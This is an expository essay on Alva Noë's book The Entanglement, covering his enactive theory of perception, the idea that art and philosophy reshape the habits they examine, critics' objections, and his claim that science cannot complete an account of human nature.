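# Alva Noë's The Entanglement: art, philosophy, human nature and thinking machines

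## Who Noë is and what the book builds on

*The Entanglement* (2023), subtitled *How Art and Philosophy Make Us What We Are*, is a book by Alva Noë, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. Noë argues that art and philosophy are an ordinary part of human life, not extras that people add once their basic needs are met. People talk, dance and make pictures. They also write poems, stage ballets and hang paintings in galleries, which are ways of reflecting on those activities and which change how everyone does them. Noë calls this mutual involvement entanglement. If he is right, human nature has no fixed form that a science could describe once and for all.

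Alva Noë took his doctorate at Harvard in 1995 and has chaired Berkeley's philosophy department. His website lists six earlier books, beginning with three on perception and consciousness: *Action in Perception* (2004), *Out of Our Heads* (2009) and *Varieties of Presence* (2012). He turned to art with *Strange Tools* (2015). He has also worked closely with dancers, as philosopher-in-residence with The Forsythe Company and in collaborations with Deborah Hay and others, which helps explain why he so often uses choreography as an example.

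He dedicated *The Entanglement* to the memory of Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), a Berkeley philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Harvard philosophy department's *In Memoriam* (2017), he argued that the field's early successes hid a mistake in its basic orientation, and the paper grew into his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described human beings as absorbed in practical dealings with the world before they form any theory of it, and Noë starts from much the same view.

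### The enactive approach

Noë calls his theory of perception the enactive approach, on which perceiving is a skilled activity that an animal carries out in its surroundings, not an event in its brain. His model case, in *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), is a blind person tapping a way through a cluttered room. The person perceives the room's layout over time, by probing and moving, and can do so only by understanding how the feel of things changes with each movement.

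Noë thinks that seeing works the same way, although it does not seem to. In *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) considers someone looking at a tomato. Only the front is in view, yet the person sees a whole tomato, with a back and an inside. He argues that this is because the person has practical knowledge that a step to the side would bring more of it into view. He calls this sensorimotor knowledge. It need not involve words, so animals without language have it too. His central claim is that having this knowledge is part of what perceiving is, rather than just something that helps an animal perceive.

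Noë opposes what the philosopher Susan Hurley named the input-output picture, in which perception carries information from the world into the mind, action carries commands out, and thought sits in between. If that were correct, Noë reasons, restoring the input to a blind person's eyes should restore sight. The medical literature on people born with cataracts suggests otherwise. When surgeons removed the bandages from a patient known as S.B., he saw a blur and worked out that it was a face only because a voice was coming from it. A month later he could at first seem normally sighted, but he did not look round a room when he sat down.

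Noë concedes that this evidence has a gap. Eyes and visual cortex that have lain idle for decades may produce abnormal sensations, which alone could explain the blur. So he adds experiments with distorting goggles, which Ivo Kohler reported in 1951. The light that reaches the wearer's eyes is sharply focused and full of information, and only the relation between moving and seeing has changed. Yet one of Kohler's subjects saw walls slant, trucks bend and houses topple whenever he moved his head. Wearers who keep actively exploring their surroundings come to see normally again, and then taking the goggles off disrupts their vision in the same way. This is good evidence that seeing where things are depends on knowing how movement changes what one sees. However, as Noë himself points out, the goggles did not disrupt how wearers saw colour and brightness. The further claim that seeing consists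 in such knowledge is philosophical, and goggle experiments could not settle it.

Noë's later books build on his view of perceiving as a kind of activity. In the 2021 paper he calls it habitual activity, which belongs to a person even when the person is not controlling it, and which the person can come to notice. People do not usually decide to look around or work hard at it, but looking around is not merely a process in their nerves either. Noë then compares experience to a work of art, because reflecting on it keeps turning up new possibilities in it. By this point his theory of vision has become a theory of habits and of what happens when people attend to them, which is the subject of *Strange Tools*.

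### *Strange Tools*

*Strange Tools* (2015) begins its argument with what Noë calls organized activities. In a passage reproduced on a blog (Man Without Qualities' *Art and Human Nature* (2015)), he gives talking, walking, eating, perceiving and driving as examples, and describes human life as one big nest of them. Nobody designs the pattern of a conversation or of a walk down the street. People find themselves already caught up in it, but they also exercise their agency by taking part. Ohta (2018), reviewing the book, defines an organized activity as one in which people deal with their surroundings and each other, mostly semi-automatically but always intelligently and responsively.

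Tools give these activities much of their structure. Noë's favourite example is the doorknob, which people turn without thinking when they want to leave a room. In Flavorwire's *Art Is a Tool for Reorganizing Our Lives*, an interview about the book, he imagines an anthropologist from a remote planet who does not know what human bodies are like and would need some ingenuity to make sense of a doorknob. The knob makes sense only against a background of hands, doors, rooms and habits of coming and going, and people who share that background never notice it. The same is true of language, pictures and email. Each brings habits with it, and after a while people can hardly think of themselves apart from what they use. Some tools even extend what their users can think. Noë says that he could not think certain thoughts without arithmetical notation.

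For Noë, an artist takes a tool out of the setting where it is normally used. Van Cleave (2020), in a review of *Strange Tools* for teachers, illustrates this with photographs. A shopper looking at a picture in a clothing catalogue pays attention to the shirt rather than the picture. When a photographer hangs a picture as art, no shirt is for sale and no caption settles what the picture is for, so viewers begin to look at the picture itself and at what they normally do with pictures. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal turned upside down, signed and exhibited, is the standard example. Similarly, people at a wedding simply dance, but Noë says a choreographer who puts dancing on a stage is no longer dancing but displaying the fact that human beings are creatures who dance, much as a developer's model apartment displays a home in which nobody lives. The movements may be identical. Van Cleave,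 though sympathetic, admits that choreographed dance still looks like dancing to him.

Noë's earlier book *Strange Tools* takes its title from his view that a work of art is a tool that has lost its ordinary use and so lets people notice how tools of that kind organize them. He thinks philosophers do for thinking and talking what choreographers do for dancing. He also holds that people change when they see how they are organized, and he calls this change reorganization.

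Mohan Matthen, a philosopher at Toronto, made the fullest criticism of this account in a 2016 review of *Strange Tools*. He found the central ideas original and important but doubted that Noë had said clearly what an organized activity is. Noë introduces the notion with breastfeeding, which he describes as primitive, skilful, structured, cooperative, functional and pleasurable, and later as habitual. Matthen goes through the other examples and finds that, except for conversation, none has all of these features: dancing need not be cooperative or serve a function, driving is not primitive, and seeing is not cooperative and may give no pleasure. Breastfeeding itself is often unpleasant, and so hard to learn that "primitive" is a doubtful word for it.

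Replacing the list with something like Ohta's definition would cover every example, but it would also cover nearly everything people do. Matthen worried that readers lose track of which activities art can reorganize, and a looser definition makes that worse. He brings up skilled observers such as microscopists, who inspect what they see deliberately and thoughtfully without doing anything aesthetic. Noë needs a way to distinguish what they do from what a painter's audience does, and the word "organized" does not provide one.

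Matthen also objects to Noë's claim that a work of art has no function. Noë at one point calls art the subversion of function, yet he also writes that "we make strange tools to investigate ourselves". If people make art to investigate themselves, then self-investigation is its function. Van Cleave inadvertently supports Matthen by presenting self-understanding and reorganization as art's "essential function" throughout the summary. Alpert (2015), in another review of *Strange Tools*, complains that Noë does not acknowledge how contentious it is to deny that art has a function.

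The objection weakens most of the book only slightly. Noë can still say that art does not have the function its materials had, and that nobody can look up what a given painting is for, as they can with a passport photo. Matthen suspects that he meant little more than this. But Noë also relies on his denial that art has a function when he rejects evolutionary explanations of art, and the objection does weaken that argument. If making and contemplating art helps people, a biologist may reasonably ask whether it helped their ancestors too.

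Matthen flatly rejected the comparison with philosophy. He wrote that philosophy is investigation, just as chemistry is, and that a philosopher who asks what biologists may mean by "function" is not rearranging biology as a choreographer rearranges dancing. Noë kept the comparison, which appears in the subtitle of the 2023 book.

### From strange tools to entanglement

The word "entanglement" became central when Noë answered his critics. In April 2016 the philosophers Noël Carroll, A. W. Eaton and Paul Guyer commented on *Strange Tools* (2015) at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. A journal printed their comments the next year with his reply, *Art and Entanglement in Strange Tools* (2017). He then reworked the reply into a shorter essay with the same main title (2018). In the essay he says that entanglement had been his true focus in *Strange Tools*, although he had not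 used the word there.

Noë explains the idea by distinguishing first-order from second-order activities. A first-order activity is doing something, such as dancing at a party or showing someone a photograph of one's children. In a second-order activity, people such as choreographers and painters take a first-order activity as their material and think about it, criticize it or depict it. Alpert found that the fourth chapter of *Strange Tools* already contained these two levels and the claim that art changes the activities it came from. The new element is Noë's insistence that "a simple opposition of first order and second order is inadequate" as an account of how art and life are related.

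He gives several reasons. The materials of art are seldom purely first-order. Ballet, for instance, grew partly out of courtly manners and a theory of how to regiment the body, and choreographers always build on other choreographers. Noë also holds that art arises from first-order activities "spontaneously and even necessarily". In his view, people find themselves shaped by habits they did not create, as Gregor Samsa in Kafka's story wakes up in a body he did not choose, and the impulse to make art or philosophy is an impulse to get their bearings. Finally, he suggests that the dependence may run both ways. Irony presupposes straight talk, but perhaps straight talk also presupposes irony, and likewise there may be no first order independent of the second. In 2018 he qualified this idea with a "maybe", but the thesis of the 2023 book is that among human beings the first order never occurs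 without the second, and the second changes the first.

The claim that art is necessary is the boldest of these and has the least support. If people feel lost in their habits, that would explain why some of them make art, but it would not show that every human community must make it.

Noë also uses the idea of entanglement to answer critics of theories of art who ask how to tell what counts as art. He recalls carrying a sculpture by Robert Goodnough, made of sharp pieces of steel bolted together, through an airport. A security guard pulled him out of the line and asked in exasperation what it was. When he told her it was art, she looked relieved and, after another look, let him through, remarking that there was "not a lot of art in this art". Noë is struck that she stopped asking what the object was for as soon as she heard the word "art". He concludes that "Is it art?" is always a legitimate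 question, and that if art and life are entangled, there can be no procedure for answering it.

This does not answer Matthen's complaint about organized activity, and in one respect it makes the complaint stronger. Noë says that only someone with a clear conception of the difference between the levels can see how they are entangled. He therefore still needs to give an account of the first order, now while holding that nobody ever finds it by itself.

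### The 2023 book

Noë had settled on the term "entanglement" by the time of *Entanglement and Ecstasy in Dance, Music, and Philosophy* (2021), a reply to another set of critics. *The Entanglement* develops the idea in full, in twelve chapters divided into three parts. The first part presents case studies that pair pictures with seeing, writing with speech, and choreography with dancing. In the second, Noë asks what the aesthetic is and what place it has in people's lives. The third is about science and what happens when scientists make human beings their object. The later chapters also cover sex and gender, the body, style, psychology, AI, and the idea of nature. Chapter 11 is titled "The Seepage Problem", which Luers (2025), in a review of the book, explains as the fact that culture shapes even the most objective fields of inquiry.

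Noë dated the preface August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the book is not a response to the chatbots that followed. His detailed case against machine thinking came later, in a 2024 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. The Royal Institute of Philosophy longlisted *The Entanglement* for its Nayef Al-Rodhan Book Prize. In June 2024, the American Society for Aesthetics gave the book that year's award for the best monograph (Van Camp, 2024, *Alva Noë Wins Outstanding Monograph Prize*). A committee of three senior members chose it from ten nominations.

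## How art and philosophy change the habits they examine

Noë thinks that art and philosophy change people, and that anyone can trace this change in familiar cases. When an artist or philosopher puts a habit on display, what the audience notices feeds back into ordinary life, and later generations pick up a habit already shaped by that reflection. Noë calls this process looping. Zurkic, in *The Entanglement by Alva Noë*, calls the book a series of careful demonstrations rather than a manifesto, so Noë's case depends heavily on how convincing his examples are.

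### Dancing

*Dancer From the Dance*, a *Harper's Magazine* excerpt from the 2023 book, describes a young child dancing. She may have watched Billie Eilish or Taylor Swift videos and danced with her mother, and from this she has a sense of which movements feel right. This sense has a lot to do with what would look right to other people. She is moving according to choreographic ideas she did not invent. In Noë's view, her own urge to move is already entangled with ideas from art about how people ought to move. He adds that people take on such ideas naturally and cannot avoid it.

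In this example Noë goes further than he did in *Strange Tools*, at least as Matthen read that book. Matthen contrasted the ballet dancer Misty Copeland with a child who dances spontaneously. The child is enjoying herself, whereas Copeland and her choreographer reflect on how people move to a rhythm and rework those movements for display. On the newer account, even the child has an audience in mind. Likewise, the wedding guests in *Strange Tools* simply dance, but they got some of their steps, and much of their idea of how a dancing couple looks, from stages and films. A choreographer who uses wedding dancing as material is therefore reworking something earlier choreographers helped to make. If the new piece catches on, guests at later weddings will dance a little differently again.

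It is less clear that reflection caused the change in the child's dancing. She might simply copy what she sees, and a pop video does not obviously make anyone question what dancing is. Noë's best reply is that she cares how her dancing looks, which copying alone does not require. If she thinks of herself as someone others might watch, she already treats dancing as something to look at as well as something to do, and a choreographer develops the same attitude much further. However, a child could also learn to see herself as others see her from ordinary teasing and praise, so the example does not show that she got this attitude from art.

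Art does not always disrupt its audience's habits. In *Art as Philosophical Practice* (2015), a conversation with the writer Lawrence Weschler, Noë describes a piece that the choreographer Sarah Michelson staged at the Whitney Museum in New York. Dancers repeated a strict spinning motion for about ninety minutes while sweat darkened their costumes, so that the audience saw both hard labour and angelic grace. Noë was deeply moved, but the friend beside him, a lover of art, told him it was the dullest experience of his life.

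Noë does not count the friend's boredom against the piece, because he thinks works of art are hard to see at first and viewers have to work to bring them into focus, with whatever help the artist gives them. Frederik Bjerregaard-Nielsen (2024), reviewing the book in *The Review of Metaphysics*, reports a similar example, in which a painting means nothing to a visitor at an exhibition until a friend's pointers, or some knowledge of the period, allow her to see it. Conversation often helps people see a work, and Noë complains that dancers who think they work purely with their bodies overlook how much they depend on conversation.

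So art changes people's habits only when enough of them do this work. That fits badly with Noë's statement, which Bjerregaard-Nielsen quotes, that art is disruptive "always" and "everywhere". Noë could mean that artists always try to disrupt. If he means that they always succeed, his bored friend is a counterexample, unless the friend remembered the piece later, as Noë hoped he might.

### Pictures

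People usually see pictures in a setting that determines what they are for, such as a passport, an advertisement or a family album. Noë noticed how much this matters after he photographed a Dürer portrait in Vienna of a merchant with long blond hair and a beret. The photograph also showed Noë's own reflection in the glass, holding the phone. When his young son later came across the photograph, Noë asked him what it was a picture of. The boy didn't recognize his father and guessed George Washington and Martin Luther King Jr.

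Noë says that both likenesses were good and that the boy lacked the context in which the photograph made sense. He told Weschler that the idea of a strange tool came from cases like this one, in which a picture loses its caption and usual purpose and people can become blind even to what it depicts. The story supports a weaker claim, that people often need a caption to know whom a picture shows, though they seldom need one to see that it shows a man. The boy saw two men and was wrong about who they were, and a reflection lying across a painting is hard to make out anyway.

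The artistic use of pictures does not depend on the stronger claim. Visitors to a gallery can study how a portrait works as a picture even if they see at once that it shows a man. For the effect on everyday seeing, Noë relies on Anne Hollander, a historian of art and dress, who held that pictures set the standard by which people judge what they see directly. Someone looking in a bedroom mirror, for example, mentally crops the reflection to a face and shoulders, as in a portrait. Noë rejects Plato's claim that making pictures is easy because anyone can hold up a mirror, since people come upon reflections rather than make them. But if Hollander is right, people still treat their reflections as pictures, and when they worry about how they look or what to wear, they are partly worrying about how they would look in a picture.

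This is a better example of looping than the dancing child, because Hollander identifies what people carry over from pictures. They attend only to head and shoulders, though nothing about a mirror requires it. But school and passport photographs are cropped the same way, and neither is art. To attribute the habit to art, Noë would also need historical evidence, perhaps that portrait painters developed the format and photographers adopted it from them. That is plausible, and historians could check it.

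### Writing and the puzzle about origins

Noë thinks of pictures and writing as two forms of one practice. Pezzano's *Ways of Thinking* (2024) explains that Noë calls both "graphemes", meaning graphical tools with which people think about the world and their problems. Linguists use the word more narrowly, for the smallest units of a writing system. Pezzano himself thinks that the more people use written words, the more they think in text and suppose that all thinking is like text. He points out that teachers correct young children's spelling and phrasing but rarely their drawings, as if drawing were mere self-expression and only writing had rules.

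Writing also affects how people speak. Literate people hear speech as a row of separate words, and many of them judge speech by whether it would look correct on a page. Yet Noë concludes that the writerly attitude, in which people treat speech as something they could write down, must have come before writing itself. The first people to write down speech must already have thought of it as having parts that marks could stand for, and they could not have learned this from writing.

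Plato set out a similar puzzle in the *Meno*. Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Someone who already knows has no need to look, and someone who doesn't know would fail to recognize the answer. Socrates replies that learning is recollecting, and he questions an enslaved boy until the boy works out how to double the area of a square. In *Strange Tools* Noë took recollecting to mean seeing how the things one already knows are connected. On a similar view, the inventors of writing made explicit what speakers were already doing. People who have no script still pay attention to speech, as well as using it, when they ask one another to repeat a word, correct a child's pronunciation, make puns or argue about what somebody meant.

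The puzzle about writing, like Meno's, is less daunting if people can know something partly. The earliest Mesopotamian tablets were mostly accounts, and scribes used signs for goods and quantities, not to record speech. Later they used some signs for their sounds, for instance to write names. Each step took a little attention to the sounds of words and probably made the next step easier, so the inventors of writing did not need the whole writerly attitude in advance.

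Part of Noë's argument still holds, because some reflection on speech came before writing that recorded it. A scribe who first used the sign for one word to write another that sounded similar had to notice the sound apart from the meaning. The scribe could not have learned to do this from a script that recorded sounds. But writing is only about five thousand years old and speech is far older, so people could have talked for a very long time before anyone reflected on speech in this way.

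### Irony and straight talk

Noë needs a different argument to show that talk and reflection on talk go together from the beginning, and he tries to base one on his suggestion that irony is a precondition of straight talk. Speaking seriously, in his view, means committing oneself to what one says, and this makes sense only for someone who could also use the words without that commitment, as people do when they joke, quote or pretend. The suggestion sounds backwards because someone who hears "lovely weather" during a downpour gets the joke only by knowing what the words mean when a speaker is serious.

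The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a comparable claim about belief. He argued that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief. On his view, believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken. That requires grasping the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be, which involves having the concept of belief. His example is someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised because he realizes that his belief was false. If Davidson is right, people did not have beliefs for a while before they began thinking about beliefs. Noë wants to say, similarly, that people did not talk for a while before irony was added.

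Small children are a difficulty for both arguments. Most children do not pass standard false-belief tests until they are about four, and they usually understand irony later than that. Yet two-year-olds talk and seem to believe things. Noë's conversation with Weschler suggests a reply. When Weschler proposed that art takes people back to a childhood state of not knowing what is going on, Noë disagreed, saying "We're never so young as to be before the framing." A two-year-old learns to speak among people who joke and quote, and who ask her whether she really means what she says. On this reply, a community must be capable of irony, but each speaker need not be. That claim is more believable than the original but weaker, because a community could be capable of joking about its words without having produced any poets or philosophers.

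Noë could have found more support in Jacques Derrida. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had set aside words spoken on a stage or in a poem as parasitic on serious speech. Derrida replied in the early 1970s that a serious promise works only because its words follow a repeatable pattern, and that people can also quote or act out anything they can repeat. On this view, serious speech depends partly on the possibility of unserious speech, which is very close to what Noë wants to show.

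Bjerregaard-Nielsen complains that Noë treats Derrida, Merleau-Ponty and Friedrich Nietzsche briefly, confines them to footnotes or leaves them out altogether. The neglected ideas include Derrida's attack on the tradition that ranks writing below speech, Merleau-Ponty's analyses of habit and style, and Nietzsche's view of human life as an aesthetic phenomenon. Noë mostly owes Nietzsche credit for having already described human beings as their own creation. Neglecting the other two weakens his book more, because he could have used an argument of Derrida's, and Merleau-Ponty's account of habit might have helped him say what an organized activity is, which Matthen had found unclear.

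### Philosophy as interruption

Noë's model philosopher is Socrates. In the discussion with Weschler, Noë describes him as someone who interrupted conversations by making people define words they had been using without trouble, though people often remember him as a master of conversation. Noë contrasts this with the recitation of Homeric poetry, in which people memorized language in chunks and took it for granted. He describes philosophy as an attempt to write everything down and find the structure in ordinary talk. In that sense, Socrates had the writerly attitude although he never wrote. Luers similarly describes philosophy in the 2023 book as a tool for questioning the terms people think with, without aiming at final answers.

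Matthen thinks that philosophers investigate things just as chemists do, and he supports his objection with a passage from *Strange Tools*. Noë writes there that visitors from space could decipher books of philosophy and still make no sense of them, because they would not share the puzzlement that gave rise to the books. Matthen replies that a visitor from space could understand Noë's claim that consciousness is not in the head. He adds that Plato likewise meant his claim that knowledge is recollection as a plain statement of fact.

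Noë's own work supports Matthen's view that philosophy is investigation. He defended the enactive approach with evidence about distorting goggles and patients who had recovered from cataracts, and he offered it as true. But philosophers can change something by investigating it. Salt stays the same whatever chemists find out about it, but if a philosopher persuades people that "consent" covers fewer cases than they had assumed, they begin to use the word differently, and the next philosopher to examine consent will find the concept changed. Noë can therefore accept Matthen's view and still hold that philosophy reorganizes what it investigates, though he would have to give up his suggestion in *Strange Tools* that philosophers arrive at understanding rather than positive knowledge.

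### Causes, concepts and the oldest pictures

Noë argues that people never engage in first-order activities, such as talking, without also engaging in second-order ones that examine them. This thesis combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The causal claim is that art and philosophy change ordinary habits. The conceptual claim is that nothing would count as human talk unless people could question it. The historical claim is that art was present from the start.

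The causal claim, that art and philosophy change the habits they examine, has the best support. Portraits probably changed how people look at themselves in mirrors, and writing has changed how people think about speech. But no number of such examples can show that people have never danced or talked without art's influence, since people might have danced for a hundred thousand years before anyone made an art of it.

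The conceptual claim depends on the arguments about irony and belief, and if they succeed, it needs no evidence about the past. But they would show only that people who talk are able to reflect on their talk. People can have an ability for a long time without using it much, so the conceptual claim doesn't establish the historical one. The historical claim wouldn't prove the conceptual one either, since art and language could be equally old and still be independent of each other.

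Noë told Weschler in conversation that people in the remote past began to make pictures, to dress and to talk all at once. He is more careful in the book. According to Bjerregaard-Nielsen, he reaches no conclusion there about how the species developed, but seems to suggest that early art such as cave painting was fundamental to that development, or even necessary.

In January 2026 Griffith University announced that a team it had helped lead had found the oldest reliably dated cave art, a hand stencil on Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia. The team dated mineral deposits that had formed over the pigment and found that the stencil is at least 67,800 years old. The earliest known figurative picture is more recent. It is in a cave on Sulawesi, shows human-like figures with a pig, and is at least 51,200 years old, according to *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (2024).

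The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, more than 200,000 years older than the stencil, so these dates do not show that art is as old as our species. Noë can fairly answer that most early art would have perished, and that dances and songs leave no trace. That explains why evidence might be missing, but it doesn't show that the art existed.

The finds also raise the question of whether only our species made art. Hyperallergic's *This Handprint May Be the World's Oldest Rock Art* reports that the previous record was rock art in Spain, about 66,000 years old, which researchers have attributed to Neanderthals. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* also mentions 57,000-year-old engraved bones that researchers attribute to Neanderthals. If these attributions are right, our species was not the only one to make such marks. Noë could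 simply count Neanderthals among the creatures he is describing.

A harder problem comes from R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher and archaeologist. In *The Principles of Art* (1938) he took Paleolithic cave paintings to be works of magic, which he distinguished from art proper. He defined magic as arousing emotions so that people can use them in practical life, for example in hunting. If he was right about the caves, the painters used pictures for a practical purpose, much as people now use passport photographs, and their work would be first-order by Noë's standards.

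The Muna stencil may count against this, because someone later narrowed its fingers so that the hand looks like a claw. Whoever did this was not content with the outline a hand naturally leaves, and may have been exploring what a stencil could show. But the claw could equally have had a use in magic, and Adam Brumm, who co-led the study, says its meaning is a matter for speculation. Better dating would not settle the question. Noë holds that there is no procedure for deciding whether something is art. He could at least tell the airport guard what his steel sculpture was, but nobody can do that for the stencil.

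## Why Noë holds that science cannot complete the account of human nature

Scientists who study human nature often try to separate what people have learned from what they would be like without that learning. Noë thinks they cannot succeed, because people reflect on whatever they do and change it by reflecting.

Noë begins from the view that anyone who can talk can also reflect on talk. He points to irony and, in the unSILOed Podcast's *How Art and Philosophy are Critically Intertwined*, to the misunderstandings that every speaker has to clear up. Noë adds that reflecting changes the person who does it. In Love and Philosophy's *Life after Life*, he remembers keeping a diary when he was ten or eleven and noticing how much habit organized his life, even his path to school. He now thinks that writing about oneself is also a way of becoming someone, since people who notice what they are doing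 stop acting quite as they did before.

If reflecting on what they do always changes how people do it, nobody will find a layer of human behaviour that reflection has not affected. A scientific account of people is also a reflection on them, and the people it describes can read it and change in response. In 1948 the biologist Alfred Kinsey estimated that more than a third of American men had had some homosexual experience since adolescence. Statisticians criticized his sample, but his estimate helped to change how Americans behaved. Many gay men who read it concluded that they were much less alone than they had supposed, and some began to organize politically.

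Noë concludes that human beings are "an aesthetic phenomenon", in a 2023 passage quoted in *Texte zum Thema „Entanglement“* (Zeitschrift Kunst Medien Bildung, 2025). In *Über das Töpfern, Taylor Swift und Sex Pistols*, an interview with the education researchers Fatma Kargin and Manuel Zahn, he explains that people get into an aesthetic predicament when their usual ways of acting and understanding fail and they cannot yet tell how to go on. "Aesthetic" here does not mean beautiful, and such a predicament can arise in a family quarrel or in politics as well as in front of a painting. People have to reorganize themselves to get out of it. Because these predicaments keep arising, people are never finished and cannot settle once and for all what they are, just as critics cannot settle what a painting means.

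Noë's argument is weakest in the step from "never without reflection" to "inseparable from reflection". No plant grows without seed and soil, yet a botanist can sow the same seeds in two soils and find out what the soil contributes. Psychologists do something similar with people, and Noë has relied on their results. Kohler's subjects had grown up among pictures and books, but walls still looked slanted to them when they put on distorting goggles. Somebody who has read about the experiment would presumably see the same thing. Reflection does not seem to have changed this fact about human vision, and Noë's enactive approach depends on that fact being stable.

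### Sex, the body and style

Noë argues that people always bring some idea of themselves to sex, even though it seems purely bodily. Other animals have sex, and nobody needs a book or a painting for it. But a woman may think of herself as a wife, a lesbian or a sinner, or worry about whether she is attractive, and she picked up these ideas partly from novels and films. If a scientist could remove all these ideas, what remained would not be a purer form of human sex.

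Noë describes the rest of bodily life in terms of style. In the interview with Kargin and Zahn, he says that he came to this idea through his theory of perception. On that theory, seeing and hearing are different ways of exploring the world, and he now calls the difference between them one of style, like the difference between kinds of punk rock. Other people can also see, criticize and imitate a style. Noë compares it to a musical score. There was a score for being a Londoner in the 1920s, which everyone performed slightly differently, and a person who performed it well might inspire others to copy them. He has one style with his interviewers and another with his daughter, but he cannot have none, because he is always showing himself to somebody.

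Noë says that biologists may have no use for the concept of race, and perhaps none even for gender, yet nothing in people's lives is more real. People try to live up to their idea of how a man, a Black person or a gay person behaves, and so they help make the stereotype true. Noë calls this "looping", a term he takes from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied how people change in response to how experts classify them.

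The argument works well for identities, because nobody could be a 1920s Londoner in the relevant sense without some notion of how such people carry themselves. It works less well for the body as a whole. A contraceptive pill prevents ovulation whatever the woman taking it thinks about sex, and pharmacologists can explain why. The pill also changed what many people thought sex was for, which pharmacologists could not have worked out from the hormones. This suggests a division of labour between biologists and people who study culture, which Noë partly accepts. Bjerregaard-Nielsen reads him as saying that human nature is essentially cultural but rooted in the body, which limits what people can become. Noë told Kargin and Zahn much the same, saying that there will always be gravity, ageing, desire and curiosity, and that in some respects people are probably not flexible at all.

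### The seepage problem

Noë is much less cautious in chapter 11 of *The Entanglement*. A philosopher who reviews on Goodreads as Nat quotes page 200, where Noë writes that science is in good order but that human beings are "not a fitting subject" for it. Noë's reason is that "We are the one thing that admits no fixed points of any kind." Nat takes this to mean that the human sciences are impossible, and remarks that philosophers rarely say so outright. If Noë was right in the interview about gravity and ageing, his claim that we admit no fixed points is an exaggeration.

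The seepage problem in the chapter's title is different. If Luers interprets it correctly, the problem is that culture influences scientists' work, which happens in physics as much as in psychology, so it cannot be what makes human beings a special case. This influence need not make results false either. For example, water freezes at 32 degrees on Daniel Fahrenheit's scale, even though the scale owes a good deal to the habits of eighteenth-century instrument makers.

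In the human sciences, however, culture shapes what is studied as well as how it is studied. Noë gave a good example in *Neuroscience Gets in the Way of Appreciating Art* (2022), a Nautilus interview with the magazine's editor, Kevin Berger. He hears people say that they have "prefrontal issues", or that their limbic self is fine, as though neuroscientists had shown that rationality is what the prefrontal cortex does. A psychologist who asks such people about their inner lives will hear some of the vocabulary they learned from earlier psychologists and journalists. This is a problem for research that relies on self-reports, but it matters much less for research that measures reaction times.

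Hacking described the people classified by the human sciences as "moving targets", but he did not conclude that those sciences were impossible. He also allowed that one condition could be both a moving target and a stable biological fact, and gave autism as his example. Autistic children and their families respond to what doctors say about autism, and over the years the diagnosis and the behaviour have changed together. Yet something in the children's brains may stay the same whatever anyone calls it. Noë needs a reason other than looping to rule out this combination for human nature in general.

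According to the book's abstract, Noë discusses psychology and AI while examining what entanglement implies for the project of applying science to human beings. The publisher writes that neither biology, cognitive science nor AI "can tell a complete story of us". Luers adds that the book shows AI, which people often imagine as pure rationality, to be a human project full of its makers' biases and desires. This point is about AI's origins and would hold whether or not AI systems could think.

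Noë called the last chapter "Nature after Art", and the publisher's description concludes that human nature is not a natural phenomenon. This makes better sense as a claim about order than as a literal one, which would be hard to believe of an animal that evolved, eats and dies. On this reading, human nature was never complete before art came along, so nobody can describe it first and then add art as a decoration.

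### Neuroaesthetics

Noë's most detailed disagreement with scientists is over neuroaesthetics, the attempt to explain art and people's responses to it by studying the brain. He told Berger that neuroaestheticians treat a work of art as a trigger for some response in the viewer. A Mondrian activates colour-sensitive cells, but so does a highlighter pen. Noë thinks neuroaestheticians cannot explain why the Mondrian is artistically interesting and the pen is not, because they simply pick a class of stimuli and call it art.

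Noë also objects to how researchers measure aesthetic experience. They may record a viewer's heart rate or sweat and take a strong reaction as a sign that the work matters. But artists often make people question their emotional reactions, so a reaction cannot measure a work's significance. When Berger said that Robert Ryman's white paintings overwhelmed him, Noë answered that most people who walk through a room of them notice nothing. To see more, they would have to do the kind of work he thinks all art demands, and measuring their pulse cannot replace that work.

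Matthen agrees with Noë here, though he disagrees with him about a good deal. He thinks that even if Beethoven's last piano sonata, Op. 111, were full of musical patterns that laboratory subjects enjoy hearing one at a time, this would explain very little about why people admire the sonata.

But neuroscientists can do more than Noë's remark about the highlighter suggests. They can study how the idea of art affects a viewer, as well as isolated patterns. In 2009 Ulrich Kirk and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them abstract images, and told them that some came from a gallery and others had been made on a computer. People rated the images higher when they believed they came from a gallery, and activity in a brain region associated with reward differed too. The researchers still had to take the idea of art from the culture around them, and their scans could not show whether any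 of the images deserved the higher rating.

Berger raised the simpler objection that reading about the brain had helped him to understand his response to Gustav Klimt and to enjoy art more. Noë replied that in wanting to explore what he saw, Berger was doing philosophy. This reply is too easy, because if everything useful that someone learns from neuroscience counts as philosophy, no example could show that neuroscience helps. Noë gave a better answer later in the interview. He allowed that facts about the brain, like facts about an artist's politics, give viewers more to think about, but he denied that neuroscience is "the aesthetic arbiter".

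### Consciousness and the brain

This quarrel stems from Noë's view that neuroscientists look for the mind in the wrong place. In *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World*, a talk for the website Edge, he compares consciousness with life. Being alive is something an animal does in its surroundings, so nobody expects to find its life as a thing inside its body. He applied the idea to thinking in *Art and the Limits of Neuroscience* (2011). He argues there that a mental life requires a healthy brain and a roughly normal body and environment, and that the sort of life human beings value also requires other people. He concludes that it is the whole person, living among others, who thinks and is conscious.

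Matthen found a mistake in the version of this argument in *Strange Tools*. Noë argues there that events in the brain get their meaning from what the animal does in its environment, so meaning is not in the head, and therefore consciousness is not an event in the head either. To show that the last step does not follow, Matthen imagines that someone with a brain exactly like his is standing in Red Square while he stands in a holographic copy of it. They are conscious of different things, since only one of them sees Red Square. Yet Matthen holds that any given state of one brain is conscious if and only if the matching state of the other is, so whether a person is conscious depends on the brain, even though what they are conscious of depends partly on their surroundings.

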